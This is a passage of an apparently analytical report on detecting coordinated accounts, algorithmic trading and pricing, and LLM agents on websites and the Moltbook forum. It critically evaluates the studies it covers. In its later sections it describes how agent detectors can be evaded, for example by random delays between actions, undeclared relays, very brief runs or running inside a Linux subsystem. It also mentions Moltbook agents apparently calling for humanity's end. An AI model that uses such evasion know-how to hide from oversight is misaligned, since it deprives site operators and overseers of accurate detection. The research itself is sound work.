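The methods described so far measure coordination, and most coordination is not deceptive. Politicians post their party's message on the same day, academics promote the same conference, and news organisations cover the same events. Share buttons on news websites can also produce identical posts from people who have never heard of each other. In early tests by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, large ordinary Telegram channels looked more coordinated than campaigns the team had planted, until it adjusted for how much each channel posted.

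Differences in behaviour can help distinguish genuine campaigns from astroturfing. Schoch and colleagues argue that genuine supporters pick up a message from friends and vary it, so it spreads gradually, while hired staff receive central instructions and save effort by reusing text across accounts. As a check, they examined #allesindenArm, a German campaign in which people encouraged each other to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its participants matched each other's posts about as rarely as the random users did. This is encouraging, but it is only one campaign. Groups that give volunteers a text to paste at an agreed time could easily look like astroturfing.

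An investigator usually needs other evidence to establish that accounts are inauthentic. Twitter drew on internet addresses, industry partners and information from police. Outsiders can read the posts, and *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (Hristakieva, Da San Martino and Conti, 2021) uses measures of propaganda in data on the 2019 UK election to judge which coordinated communities were harmful. But people can post propaganda sincerely, so these measures don't establish who was behind an account.

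Inauthentic accounts may be run by people rather than programs. Secret service agents ran the South Korean campaign, and journalists found that the Russian operation hired people to work in shifts. Schoch and colleagues found that campaign accounts were busiest during office hours and quieter on days off, which were weekends in some countries and Fridays in several Muslim-majority ones. Ordinary users were more active in the evening. A program can run every day without a break, but one that its operator starts on arriving at the office would produce the same pattern.

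Bot scores also suggest that coordination and automation are distinct, though the errors of Botometer and similar tools make this evidence weaker. Pacheco and colleagues could check scores in three of their five cases, and in two of them most of the coordinated accounts looked human. Nizzoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between an account's coordination and its bot score. Conversely, the gun-control app in Pacheco's data was automated but involved no obvious fake identity, because it posted on behalf of its users.

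A similarity network can show that accounts are unlikely to be acting independently, but a team of employees, a group of volunteers and a set of LLM agents could all produce the same network. LLM agents could also avoid some habits that expose tired staff, such as pasting the same text twice. A later section covers simulations of this.

### Changes in an account's own behaviour

A newer method looks at how each account changes over time. Operators may give an old account a new purpose, or alter its habits to avoid detection. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these changes can reveal that an account is being used for manipulation.

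One method turns an account's history into a string of symbols, such as T for a tweet, r for a retweet and p for a reply, with other symbols for content such as links and images. It divides the string into sections, for example wherever the account was inactive for more than an hour, and measures the difference between each section and the next. Suppose an account tweets, replies and retweets once each in one section, then retweets three times in the next. The cosine distance between the two sections' symbol counts is 0.42, whereas it would be zero if the account had repeated the first section exactly. The method then counts how often each size of change occurs, in both actions and content, and a classifier compares this profile with those of labelled accounts.

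People usually changed moderately, between 0.1 and 0.3 on this scale. Some bots hardly changed, and others changed drastically. Accounts in the same state campaign tended to have similar profiles, which differed from one campaign to another.

Across 32 state campaigns, the method had an average F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for a test of synchronised activity, 0.56 for shared hashtags and 0.53 for shared retweets. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. Half of the accounts in each test belonged to the campaign, so flagging every account would score 0.67, higher than two of the three older methods. Many of the ordinary accounts had posted only occasionally, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise sparse records.

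The older methods did better on fox8, a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting things like cryptocurrency scams. Tests for shared retweets and synchronised activity both scored 0.99, and the behaviour-change method scored 0.94. ChatGPT varied the wording, but the bots still retweeted the same posts and were active on different schedules from the human accounts.

The behaviour-change method classifies accounts one at a time, so it avoids the billions of pairwise comparisons that can produce matches by chance. But it needs labelled examples, and in the tests on state campaigns these came from the same campaign as the account being classified. An investigator would need to know some of a campaign's members already, so these results support using the method to find the rest of a known campaign more than to discover a new one.

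## How are unlabelled algorithms identified in financial markets and retail prices?

Changes in behaviour can reveal the use of software even when investigators have no labelled examples. Economists used such changes to work out which German petrol stations had started using pricing software without announcing it. Markets suit this kind of inference because they record every order or price in a standard form with an exact time. But public data usually omit who sent each share order, so researchers studying share trading began by estimating how much of it was algorithmic.

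### Message traffic and linked orders

Trading software can send an order, cancel it and replace it many times as prices move. More automation therefore tends to mean more electronic messages for the same amount of business. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, in a study published in 2011, used this to measure algorithmic trading on the New York Stock Exchange. They counted order submissions, cancellations and trade reports, and calculated

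−(dollar volume / number of electronic messages)

If a stock trades $10 million in a day with 2,000 messages, its trading volume per message is $5,000. With 5,000 messages and the same volume, that figure falls to $2,000. The measure is the negative of volume per message, so it rises from −5,000 to −2,000. Adjusting for volume matters because people also send more messages on busy days.

The researchers tested whether algorithmic trading made shares cheaper to trade. Simply comparing stocks could mislead them, since algorithms may be used more in stocks that are already cheap to trade. They relied instead on a change in 2003, when the exchange began automatically publishing its best prices, which staff had previously published by hand. The exchange introduced this a few stocks at a time, giving algorithms faster feedback for reasons unrelated to any one stock. Message traffic, the measure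 of algorithmic trading, rose, and trading costs fell, especially for large companies. The measure gains some support from having risen when conditions improved for software. But it describes a whole stock rather than any particular trader, and it would also rise if people split the same business into smaller orders.

Joel Hasbrouck and Gideon Saar (2013) tried to follow individual programs through order data that didn't name the traders. If someone cancelled an order and another of the same size and direction appeared within 100 milliseconds, they assumed that one program had sent both. They joined these linked orders into chains. Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues (2014), in *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, describe the chains as runs of at least ten rapid submissions, cancellations and executions.

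As with accounts that share links quickly, repeated matches are much better evidence than a single one. If unrelated orders of the right size and direction arrive once a second on average, one will follow a given cancellation within 100 milliseconds about 10% of the time. A chain of ten alternating submissions and cancellations has four links from a cancellation to a new order, and all four would occur by chance about one time in 12,000. In a very busy stock, chance links would be much more common.

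### Two definitions of high-frequency trading

High-frequency trading is very fast algorithmic trading in which firms usually hold shares only briefly. Bouveret and colleagues, working for ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, used two definitions of it to measure how much took place in 100 European stocks in May 2013.

The first definition was a list of 20 trading groups, out of 394, whose main business was high-frequency trading. The team identified them from company websites, newspaper articles and industry events, and in some cases by consulting supervisors. It counted everything these groups traded as high-frequency trading. The second definition was based on speed, and counted all of a firm's trading in a stock if the fastest 10% of its order changes and cancellations in that stock came within 100 milliseconds.

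| Measure | Share by list of firms | Share by speed |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded, all exchanges | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades, all exchanges | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders, all exchanges | 58% | 76% |
| Value traded, Madrid | 0% | 32% |
| Value traded, Milan | 25% | 20% |

Investment banks account for most of the gap, because many traded quickly but not as their main business. Of all value traded, 43% met the speed test, with 19 percentage points coming from listed firms, 22 from investment banks and 2 from other firms. Only 19% of all value therefore met both definitions, while 48% met at least one.

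Bouveret and colleagues treat the list result as a lower bound, because the list leaves out the banks' fast trading, and the speed test result as an upper bound, because the test includes slow orders that banks placed for clients. These bounds are reasonable for the total, but in Milan the speed test gave a lower result than the list. In Madrid, no listed firm was a direct member of the exchange, so the list method counted any trades they made there through another member as that member's.

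The estimate also depended on the 100-millisecond threshold. A 50-millisecond threshold classified 37% of value traded as high-frequency trading, and a 500-millisecond threshold classified 60%. The direction of change could also depend on the definition. After a German law on high-frequency trading took effect in the middle of the month studied, the share of high-frequency trading on Deutsche Börse fell from 23% to 19% according to the list, but rose from 34% to 36% according to the speed test.

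Some regulators have instead used the ratio of orders to trades to identify high-frequency traders. This ratio can be high for a program that updates its prices every ten minutes and rarely trades, and low for a very fast program that trades on most of its orders. A quarter of the listed high-frequency firms had ratios of about 3 or less, and another quarter had ratios of around 64 or more. The ratio is better for judging how much load a firm puts on an exchange's systems than for finding high-frequency traders.

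### What supervisors can see

ESMA could compare definitions because it had identity codes for the members behind 456 million messages. It still had to match names to work out which codes belonged together, combining 1,211 exchange memberships into the 394 groups. The listed high-frequency groups averaged 9.1 codes each, so an analyst who treated every code as a separate trader would have badly overcounted them.

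Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to report to supervisors which person or algorithm was responsible for the decision behind each transaction and which was responsible for carrying it out. Exchanges must keep the same information for orders, including those that never trade. The firm gives each algorithm a code and must use it consistently, so a supervisor can follow one algorithm across many orders without guessing from its speed. However, the code doesn't show whether the algorithm is a simple rule or a neural network, and the supervisor depends on the firm to supply it correctly.

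Knowing that an algorithm was involved in a trade is not very informative. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, summarises guidance that ESMA published in February 2026. ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer determines at least one parameter of an order, even if a person approves the order before it goes out, and it considers professional trading without algorithms to be the exception. It also asks firms that use AI to cover its effects in their annual self-assessments, and holds firms responsible for algorithms they buy from others.

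The Dutch financial regulator (AFM) reported in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and that people usually set the approvals and limits. Agents can't connect to exchanges on their own, because access goes through brokers and the exchanges' own controls. The AFM proposed that every agent able to place, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company answerable for it. Any agent created by such an agent would have the same regulatory status, an idea that could also apply outside finance.

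### Spoofing and wash trading

Most professional trading is lawfully automated, so market surveillance mainly looks for misconduct, such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders that she does not intend to have filled. For example, a trader who wants to sell shares at a higher price places several large buy orders slightly below the current price. Other traders take these orders as a sign of demand and raise their bids. She sells to those traders, then cancels her buy orders. A surveillance system looks for this sequence of large orders on one side, a trade on the other, and quick cancellations.

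Honest traders also cancel many orders, so the sequence alone does not establish an intention to mislead, and it does not require software. Kularatnam and Stathaki (2024), in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, note that an American regulator fined nine traders at one brokerage for spoofing in 2010. Their detector reached 91% accuracy when it only had to decide whether examples labelled as spoofing were on the buy side or the sell side. When they added ordinary trading as a third option, accuracy fell to 86% and the F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.46. The labels came from a set of rules, not from proven cases, so the test measured agreement with those rules.

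In wash trading, the same party is on both sides of a trade, which makes a market look busier than it is. A supervisor with account identities can check whether the buyer and seller are the same. Outsiders studying cryptocurrency exchanges often see only times, prices and trade sizes. In *Crypto Wash Trading* (2023), Lin William Cong and colleagues used people's preference for round numbers to detect wash trading. A person might buy exactly 1 or 10 coins, but a program that invents trades of random sizes rarely produces such amounts.

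On regulated exchanges, trade sizes clustered at round numbers, while many unregulated exchanges had too few round trades. Researchers can use this shortage to estimate fake volume. Suppose regulated exchanges have three dollars of trading in other sizes for every dollar in round sizes. If only 10% of an unregulated exchange's volume is in round sizes, we would expect another 30% in other sizes, and the remaining 60% is the estimated wash trading. Cong's team estimated that wash trading made up over 70% of reported volume on the average unregulated exchange.

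The regulated exchanges serve as the null model. The estimate of fake trading will be too high if honest traders on the unregulated exchanges use fewer round sizes than traders on the regulated ones, perhaps because their software splits large orders into odd amounts. It will be too low if the people faking trades learn about the test and add some trades in round sizes.

### Sorting traders by type

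A supervisor may also want to group traders by strategy, but real traders rarely have reliable labels. In *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents*, Wilinski, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated a market with 1,590 traders of 15 known types. Two thirds of the traders were "noise traders" who bought and sold at random.

A classifier trained on labelled examples identified traders' types correctly 99% of the time using 18 features. Using only the nine features common in earlier research, such as order size, cancellation rate and time between orders, it was correct 85% of the time, compared with 67% for labelling every trader a noise trader. With those nine, it missed every trader who acted on private information about the asset's true value. These traders differed from others mainly in when they chose to buy or sell. With all 18 features, which included the profit on orders placed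 soon after a change in the true value, the classifier correctly identified about 62% of them.

The team also mixed each trader's record with those of two noise traders, much as a shared account might combine the trades of a person and a program. With the nine standard features, accuracy was then 58%, compared with 85% before mixing. Most of the drop arose because the mixed test left out the pure noise traders, whom the classifier had usually identified correctly. Without them, accuracy before mixing works out at about 59%, so mixing made little difference with these features. The choice of features had a large effect.

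These results are the best a supervisor could expect without labels. Wilinski and colleagues warn that clustering, which groups traders without labelled examples, can give incorrect or misleading results even when the types are easy to separate with labels. Their simulated traders also followed fixed rules, whereas real traders can change strategy.

### When did petrol stations start using pricing software?

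German petrol stations have had to report price changes in real time since 2013, so that drivers can compare prices. The records cover about 16,000 stations, minute by minute. In December 2017, a trade magazine reported that the Danish company a2i Systems had begun offering pricing software to German stations. The software learned from past sales, rivals' prices and conditions such as the weather. No public record showed which stations used this or similar products.

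Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, tried to identify these stations from their prices and find out whether the software had weakened competition. They looked for structural breaks, or dates when a station's pricing changed abruptly, in several markers that the software was likely to affect. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, list the four markers in a summary with the same title:

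- the number of price changes a day
- the speed of response to competitors' price changes
- the response to changes in the price of crude oil
- the response to local weather

The method is easiest to follow in a 2020 draft, in which Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used three markers: the number of price changes, their average size, and the response time to rivals. For each station and marker, they took weekly data from 2016 to 2018 and fitted the equation

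y_t = α + βD_t(τ) + γX_t + ε_t

Here y_t is the marker in week t, X_t is the price of crude oil, and ε_t is random variation. D_t(τ) is 0 before a possible break week τ and 1 from then on, so β is the size of the change at τ. The team fitted the equation for every possible break week in the middle 70% of the period. Each fit gives an F-statistic, which is larger when a break in that week explains more of the variation. The week with the largest F-statistic is the best candidate for the break.

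The Quandt likelihood ratio test uses the largest F-statistic from many possible break dates, so it requires a stricter threshold, as with higher criticism. If the researchers had known the date in advance, an F-statistic of about 3.9 would have been significant at the 5% level. Because they searched for the date, they needed 8.68.

Breaks were often large. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from about five changes a day to nine, and those with a break in response time went from an average of 80 minutes to 50. But a single break was almost useless for identifying adopters, because nearly every station had a significant break in at least one measure. The test found a break in the number of price changes at 12,402 of 13,426 stations (92%) and in the size of changes at 84%.

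A station counted as an adopter only if at least two of its markers had breaks close together in time. The 2020 draft allowed eight weeks between the breaks and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. The final version allowed four weeks and classified about 20%.

Some of these matches would occur by chance. There were about 109 possible break weeks, and if all were equally likely, unrelated breaks in two markers would fall within eight weeks of each other about 15% of the time. In the 2020 draft, 23% of stations had breaks that close together in the number and size of price changes, so well over half of these matches could be coincidences. A four-week limit lowers the chance for any one pair to about 8%, but using four markers instead of three doubles the number of pairs that could match, from three to six.

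The dates are better evidence because chance matches would be spread over the whole period, whereas the observed matches peaked in mid-2017, when the software was becoming widely available. Another market-wide change at that time could have produced the same peak, so the dates support the explanation that stations adopted the software but don't prove that any particular station did.

### Did the software raise margins?

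The researchers then compared margins (the pump price minus sales tax and the wholesale price), which averaged 7.9 cents a litre. Directly comparing adopters with other stations would be unreliable, because adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, and better managers might both buy software and earn higher margins.

To deal with this, the team used an instrument, something that affects whether a station adopts the software but has no other effect on its margins. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that they had classified as adopters. A brand's head office might pay for training or equipment, which would make adoption more likely at all its stations regardless of local conditions. The method uses only the differences in adoption that this share predicts.

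| Version | Rule for adopters | Stations classified as adopters | Rise in margins at adopters | Rise where all local stations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft | Two of three markers within eight weeks | About 30% | 9% | 28% |
| 2021 draft | Two of three markers within four weeks | About 30% | 9% | 38% |
| Final version, from Clark and Ershov's summary | Two of four markers within four weeks | About 20% | About 15% | Almost 40% |

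The last column covers postcodes with two stations in the drafts, and small markets with two or three in the final version. Even the final study's figure is not entirely settled, since MSI's notice for a talk by Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30%. The pattern of the effects is more consistent than their sizes. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in small markets only if every station adopted.

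This pattern is the main evidence that the software affected competition. If it had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. In their 2021 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues found no statistically significant change at those stations. They also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software, as might happen if the programs gradually learned that undercutting each other was unprofitable.

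Clark and Ershov report that where all stations had adopted pricing software, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to match an increase. This could partly result from how adopters were identified, since faster responses to rivals were one of the markers of adoption. The difference between cuts and increases is harder to explain that way. The researchers had no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company.

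### How the petrol-station inference could fail

A station without the software might change its prices more often because its neighbour had started to. The test could then wrongly classify both as adopters, and the study found its largest effect among such pairs. Assad and colleagues checked about 1,300 postcodes with two stations. Around 450 had only one adopter throughout, so a neighbour's adoption did not always lead the test to classify the other station as an adopter. In about 40, both stations seemed to adopt in the same month, and leaving these out did not materially change the results. In another 120, one station seemed to adopt after the other, and some of these later stations may have only been reacting slowly to their neighbour.

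A head office could also cause many stations to be misclassified at once. If it told them all to change prices more often, without any new software, their markers would break together. The instrument would not correct this, because it counts the same misclassified stations. In the 2020 draft, many stations had breaks in two markers in mid-2016, before the software was widely available. About 45% of these stations belonged to Aral and Shell, and the team suspected lingering effects of a price-matching policy that Shell had introduced in 2015.

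Even random errors would distort the estimated effect. Suppose the detection rate d and the false positive rate f are the same for every brand. As the Rogan–Gladen formula implies, differences between brands in measured adoption will then be smaller than the real differences, by a factor of d − f. The method attributes the whole difference in margins to this smaller difference in adoption, so

estimated effect = true effect / (d − f)

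If the test caught 80% of adopters and wrongly flagged 10% of other stations, a true rise of 10.5% would appear as 15%. Nobody outside the software companies and their customers knows the actual error rates. The test would also miss stations that adopted before 2016, because they had no break to find.

The 2020 draft also used local internet quality as an instrument, since the software needs a good connection. The estimated effects were in the same direction but about five times as large. Different instruments can reflect different groups of stations, but a gap this wide makes the exact size of the effect doubtful.

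Comparing the markers with software companies' customer lists would resolve much of this uncertainty. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities conduct a census of pricing software, which would also show whether rivals were using the same product. Without one, new regulations could make the markers harder to interpret. Siemroth (2026) describes a German government proposal from March 2026 to limit how often stations may raise prices. Such a rule would change pricing at every station on the same day, including those without software.

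### Using market methods on LLM agents

The petrol-station method does not need labelled examples, so an observer of LLM agents could adapt it. She could look for changes around the release of a popular agent product and require several habits to change together. She could run the same test on periods before the product existed, to see how many matches occur by chance, and compare accounts that might have used the product with accounts that could not have. Based on the simulated traders, she could also look at how accounts respond to events whose timing she knows.

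The petrol-station test needs a long record from before the change. A petrol station stays in one place, sells a standard product and has years of past prices, but an LLM agent may start on a new account with no earlier human behaviour to compare it with. An observer could still test for a break in a website's total activity, but that total would mix people and agents, so it would not show which accounts had changed. The test also looks for a single lasting change, whereas operators can switch models or rewrite instructions every few weeks. Edits, messages and purchases are also harder to compare than prices per litre, so a marker that works on one site may not work on another.

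Financial supervisors also have the advantage that traders need a broker or exchange membership to trade. Most websites let people read pages without identifying themselves, and many let them open accounts with little more than an email address. Their operators could still focus on conduct, as financial supervisors do. For example, a site that prohibits one person from voting through several accounts can enforce the rule without establishing whether a person or an LLM agent cast the votes, although it still needs evidence that the accounts are linked.

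## What traces do LLM agents leave in browsers and in posting times?

A public website can record how visitors move the mouse, click and type. An LLM agent in a real browser works in a loop. Software called a harness sends the model a screenshot or the text of the page, the model chooses an action, and the harness carries it out and sends back the result. The page receives no input while the model computes, and then several actions may follow within a second. A script doesn't have to wait for a model, and a person often keeps moving the mouse or scrolling while deciding what to do.

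### Agents, scripts and people

Choudhary and colleagues expected these pauses to reveal agents and designed four measures to capture them, such as the time before a visitor's first action, but a classifier could identify every agent session without those measures. It needed only the rate of mouse movements and the variation in how long clicks lasted. People hold the mouse button down for about a tenth of a second, varying from click to click, while the agents' clicks took less than two thousandths of a second. The agents controlled the browser through a program called Playwright, which doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does.

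Despite these large differences, some detectors that could only answer "human" or "bot" labelled many agent sessions human: 39.1% and 34.5% for two neural networks, and 30.0% for a method that combines many decision trees. A second tree-based method labelled none of them human, but it relied on features that agents happened to share with the bots, such as missing scroll data. When the team added "agent" as a third answer and supplied labelled examples, all three types of classifier it tried found every agent session in the test data and never mistook a person for an agent.

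The test conditions were quite unlike those on an ordinary website. The people solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, while the agents filled in forms, read articles and logged in. The team removed the features most closely tied to these tasks, such as typing and scrolling, and the classifiers still found every agent. But the human sessions came from a separate public dataset, which was recorded and processed differently. The classifiers could partly have learned to distinguish the two recording systems, just as bot detectors trained on cresci-2017 could learn to associate tweets about earthquakes with humans.

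The bots are a bigger problem because they were simulated, with each bot's measurements drawn from assumed distributions. In the simulated basic scripts, the mouse jumped suddenly before about 55% of clicks on average. This never happened in the 1,025 agent sessions, because Playwright doesn't generate such jumps. A real script using Playwright presumably wouldn't produce them either, so the classifier might well have called it an agent. Choudhary and colleagues accept that they are detecting automation software and not a model's reasoning. Their result is good evidence that a website can recognise Playwright, but weak evidence that it can tell an LLM agent from an ordinary script using the same tool.

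### Which model is driving the browser?

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested whether a website that already knows a visitor is an agent can identify the model. They gave 14 models the same harness and the same 1,050 tasks, which involved answering questions using Wikipedia or choosing products on Amazon. A small program in each page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes, and a classifier used 41 features of these records, such as the average gap between actions and how widely the clicks were spread.

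The average F1 score across the 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task, compared with about 7% for guessing. The paper's headline figure of "up to 96%" is the score for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the four tasks.

The most informative features included how much the gaps between actions varied and how long an agent waited before its first action. This is consistent with the earlier result, because all 14 models used the same automation software and could differ only in their pace and choices. Adding random delays between actions made the classifier much worse, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its performance. The retrained classifier relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked.

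The researchers used real websites but their own browsers, tasks and harness. The classifier performed much worse on unfamiliar tasks or sites.

| Training data | Test data | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One task | The same task | 73–79% |
| One task | The other task on the same site | 41–56% |
| Both tasks on one site | Either task on that site | 71–81% |
| Wikipedia | Amazon | 30% |
| Amazon | Wikipedia | 26% |

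Changing the harness lowered the score even more. In a test with six models, the score was 80–83% when training and test sessions used the same harness and 10–21% when they used different ones. Guessing would have scored 17%. Training on sessions from both harnesses brought the score back up to 74–81%.

A website would therefore need to record examples, on its own pages, of each combination of model and harness it wanted to recognise. This is affordable for popular combinations. Collecting all the sessions for the main experiment took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees to model providers. But a website can't collect examples of a private harness it doesn't know about.

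Open use would also involve more models and shorter visits. The classifier scored about 97% when choosing between two models and 74–78% when choosing among all 14. Its average score was 27% after ten recorded events and 72% after 100. When the researchers left one model out of the training data, the classifier was mostly better than chance at recognising it as unfamiliar. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was included in training, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at recognising it as unfamiliar on three of the four tasks, apparently because it behaved like models in the training data.

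### Signals from the connection

A website also receives technical information before a visitor clicks on anything. The visitor's software proposes encryption settings when it connects, and each page request includes headers, which are lines of text describing the browser and the request. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined this information with request timing and behaviour on the page. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and three open-source agent frameworks (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern), running each 30 times on their own website with the same prompt. A decision tree distinguished the six agents, human visitors and older web crawlers with 100% accuracy.

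The signals complemented each other. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had very similar connections, and all three sent headers naming a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window. They differed more in pace. ChatGPT sent requests in short bursts separated by long pauses, while Claude and Gemini were both consistent, Claude at a fast pace and Gemini at a slow one. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent combinations of headers that no normal browser would produce. Skyvern's headers looked like an ordinary browser's, apart from their changing order, but it filled in a form with almost no recorded key presses.

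The perfect score is probably weak evidence of how well the method would work on other websites. The researchers extracted more features (188) than they had agent runs (180). One feature recorded which pages a visitor opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last of the five test exercises in every run. A classifier could therefore separate those four agents from the other two by checking for the skipped page, but this wouldn't work on a site without that exercise. Kang and colleagues also suspect that the preferred order of encryption methods, which divided the agents neatly into two groups, reflects the computer an agent runs on rather than the agent.

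The header errors are more likely to appear on other sites because they come from the agent's software. But they identify that software rather than the model it runs. The three open-source frameworks all ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and were still easy to tell apart.

### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that behaviour alone can't reliably identify agents. They study unapproved agents on company Windows computers, where an agent typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands. Package installers and administrators' scripts do the same. Canale and Soulis say every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't AI. A detector that sees only which programs are running, what they start and whether they have a connection can't distinguish the two, so it must flag both or neither.

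How much this overlap matters depends on the base rate. If a company's computers run 40 agents and 400 other programs that leave the same traces, a rule that flags all 440 will be right only 9% of the time.

Canale and Soulis tested the argument with 12 agents they had built, three other AI programs and nine ordinary workloads, and ran each five times. Two rules based on behaviour flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector, which also checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs.

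The researchers used one workstation and consider the test too small to rank detectors. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector often depends on Windows' temporary record of recently looked-up domain names, where entries last one to five minutes. Only about a third of scans caught an agent that worked intermittently. The detector also missed agents that ran very briefly, agents inside a Linux system running on Windows, and connections through an undeclared relay, which forwards requests to an AI service under another name.

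Repeated scans would help with some of these, but not with an agent that runs for two minutes and never returns. If each hourly scan has an independent one-in-three chance of detecting an intermittent agent, eight scans will detect it at least once 96% of the time.

The same argument applies to any behaviour the detector records. A detector that measures timing could separate two programs with the same processes and connections if their timing differs. But a script that replayed a recorded agent session, including the pauses, would match the agent's timing too. A website has less evidence than a company inspecting its own computers, because it can't see whether a visitor is also connected to an AI service. Unless agents identify themselves, which a later section covers, the website has to rely on the visitor's behaviour and connection to the site.

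### Posting times on Moltbook

Outside researchers usually have even less data, such as the text and times of public posts. They have studied these mainly on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments made by 184,909 agents in the forum's first eight months. The number of active agents peaked at around 124,000 a week soon after the launch, then fell by more than 90%. Since all the accounts were supposed to belong to agents, researchers mostly asked which posts the agents had made on their own and which their owners had prompted.

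Li tried to answer this using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. If an account's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours, the mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.63 hours, so the coefficient is 0.16. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours, the mean is still 4 hours but the standard deviation is 6 hours, so the coefficient is 1.5.

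Li reasoned that an agent left to its schedule of visits, at least four hours apart, would post regularly, and that prompts from its owner at arbitrary moments would make its timing irregular. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had made the five posts needed for classification. Of these, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 for irregularity as autonomous (2.7% of all agents) and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as influenced by people (9.6% of all agents).

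A high score doesn't require a person. If a program posts at random moments, the standard deviation of its gaps equals their mean, so over a long record it will score about 1. A regular schedule can produce nearly the same score if the agent doesn't post on every visit. For an agent that visits at fixed intervals and posts on a random share q of its visits, the coefficient is

√(1 − q)

An agent that visits every four hours and posts on a quarter of its visits would score 0.87, even if no person ever intervened. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits.

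An account without an automatic schedule can also score low by chance, particularly if its record is short. An account with five posts at random moments has a 13–20% chance of scoring below 0.5, depending on which of two standard formulas the analyst uses for the standard deviation. That is close to the 15.3% of accounts that Li found below 0.5, though many of the real accounts had longer records. When Li extended the study from ten days to fourteen, the longer records alone reduced the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, as one would expect if some of the regularity was due to chance.

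The accounts classed as autonomous also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, about once every two hours. An agent that visited no more than once every four hours could reach that rate only by posting more than once on many visits, which would have made the gaps between its posts uneven. At least some of these accounts probably followed a different schedule from the one Li had in mind.

Even an agent that posts on schedule may have a very active owner. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) selected 30,076 Moltbook agents that ran on a regular schedule, by a looser definition than Li's, and interviewed the owners of 11. All 11 had given their agents guidance or source material, and some revised it when the posts became repetitive. The researchers chose many of these owners because their agents wrote unusually varied and distinctive posts, so the owners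 may be unusually involved. But these cases show that a person can influence what an agent writes without affecting when it posts.

### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-directed, so the main check on the method came from an unplanned shutdown. Moltbook had to go offline at the end of January after its database was found to be open. It returned about 44 hours later, by Li's account, with every agent's access key reset. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents had come back first and that the timing scores therefore measured human involvement.

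The outage could have produced much of this difference. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap while the site is down. With ten four-hour gaps and the one long gap, its coefficient of variation is about 1.5, so Li's method would class it as influenced by a person. Agents that posted before the outage and returned promptly after it would all have a gap like this, while agents that never returned, or joined later, would not. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but not the gap left by the outage. Calculating the scores only from posts made before the shutdown would avoid the problem.

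A quick return is also hard to interpret. If every agent needed a new key, the first to return would be those whose owners were paying attention, but an attentive owner might still let the agent post on its own.

Li's account of the shutdown is inconsistent as well. Li writes in one passage that human-operated agents returned first, and in another that agents on automatic schedules resumed before their owners did. The 36.9% Li uses for comparison doesn't match the 54.8% of agents with irregular timing in the full results. The stated start and end of the outage, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are 68 hours apart, not 44. Li completed the study in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warned that errors might remain.

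Two other checks did not support the timing scores. Li expected promotional language and owners with throwaway Twitter accounts to be further signs of human influence, but neither had more than a near-zero association with irregular timing. Li interprets this as evidence that the three signals capture independent aspects of human involvement. That is possible, because an owner could schedule advertisements at regular intervals. But three good measures of human influence should agree at least slightly, and we would also see no association if the timing scores did not measure human influence at all.

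Li's best-known conclusion depends on these scores. In the site's first days, agents seemed to claim consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism and call for the end of humanity, and their posts drew worldwide attention. Li traced six such themes to the first account that mentioned each, and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. However, only four of the six accounts had enough posts to classify. Since 84.7% of classifiable accounts were not in the autonomous group, four chosen at random would all fall outside it about half the time. Five of the themes also became at least 2.4 times less common after the shutdown, which may have been because the agents' owners put in less effort or because the novelty wore off.

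Timing was much more useful for identifying which accounts belonged together. The four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data commented on the same post 877 times, typically 12 seconds apart. Almost all of this happened on one day. Four unrelated owners would be very unlikely to produce this pattern by chance, but either an LLM agent or a simple script could have produced it.

### How many accounts were puppets?

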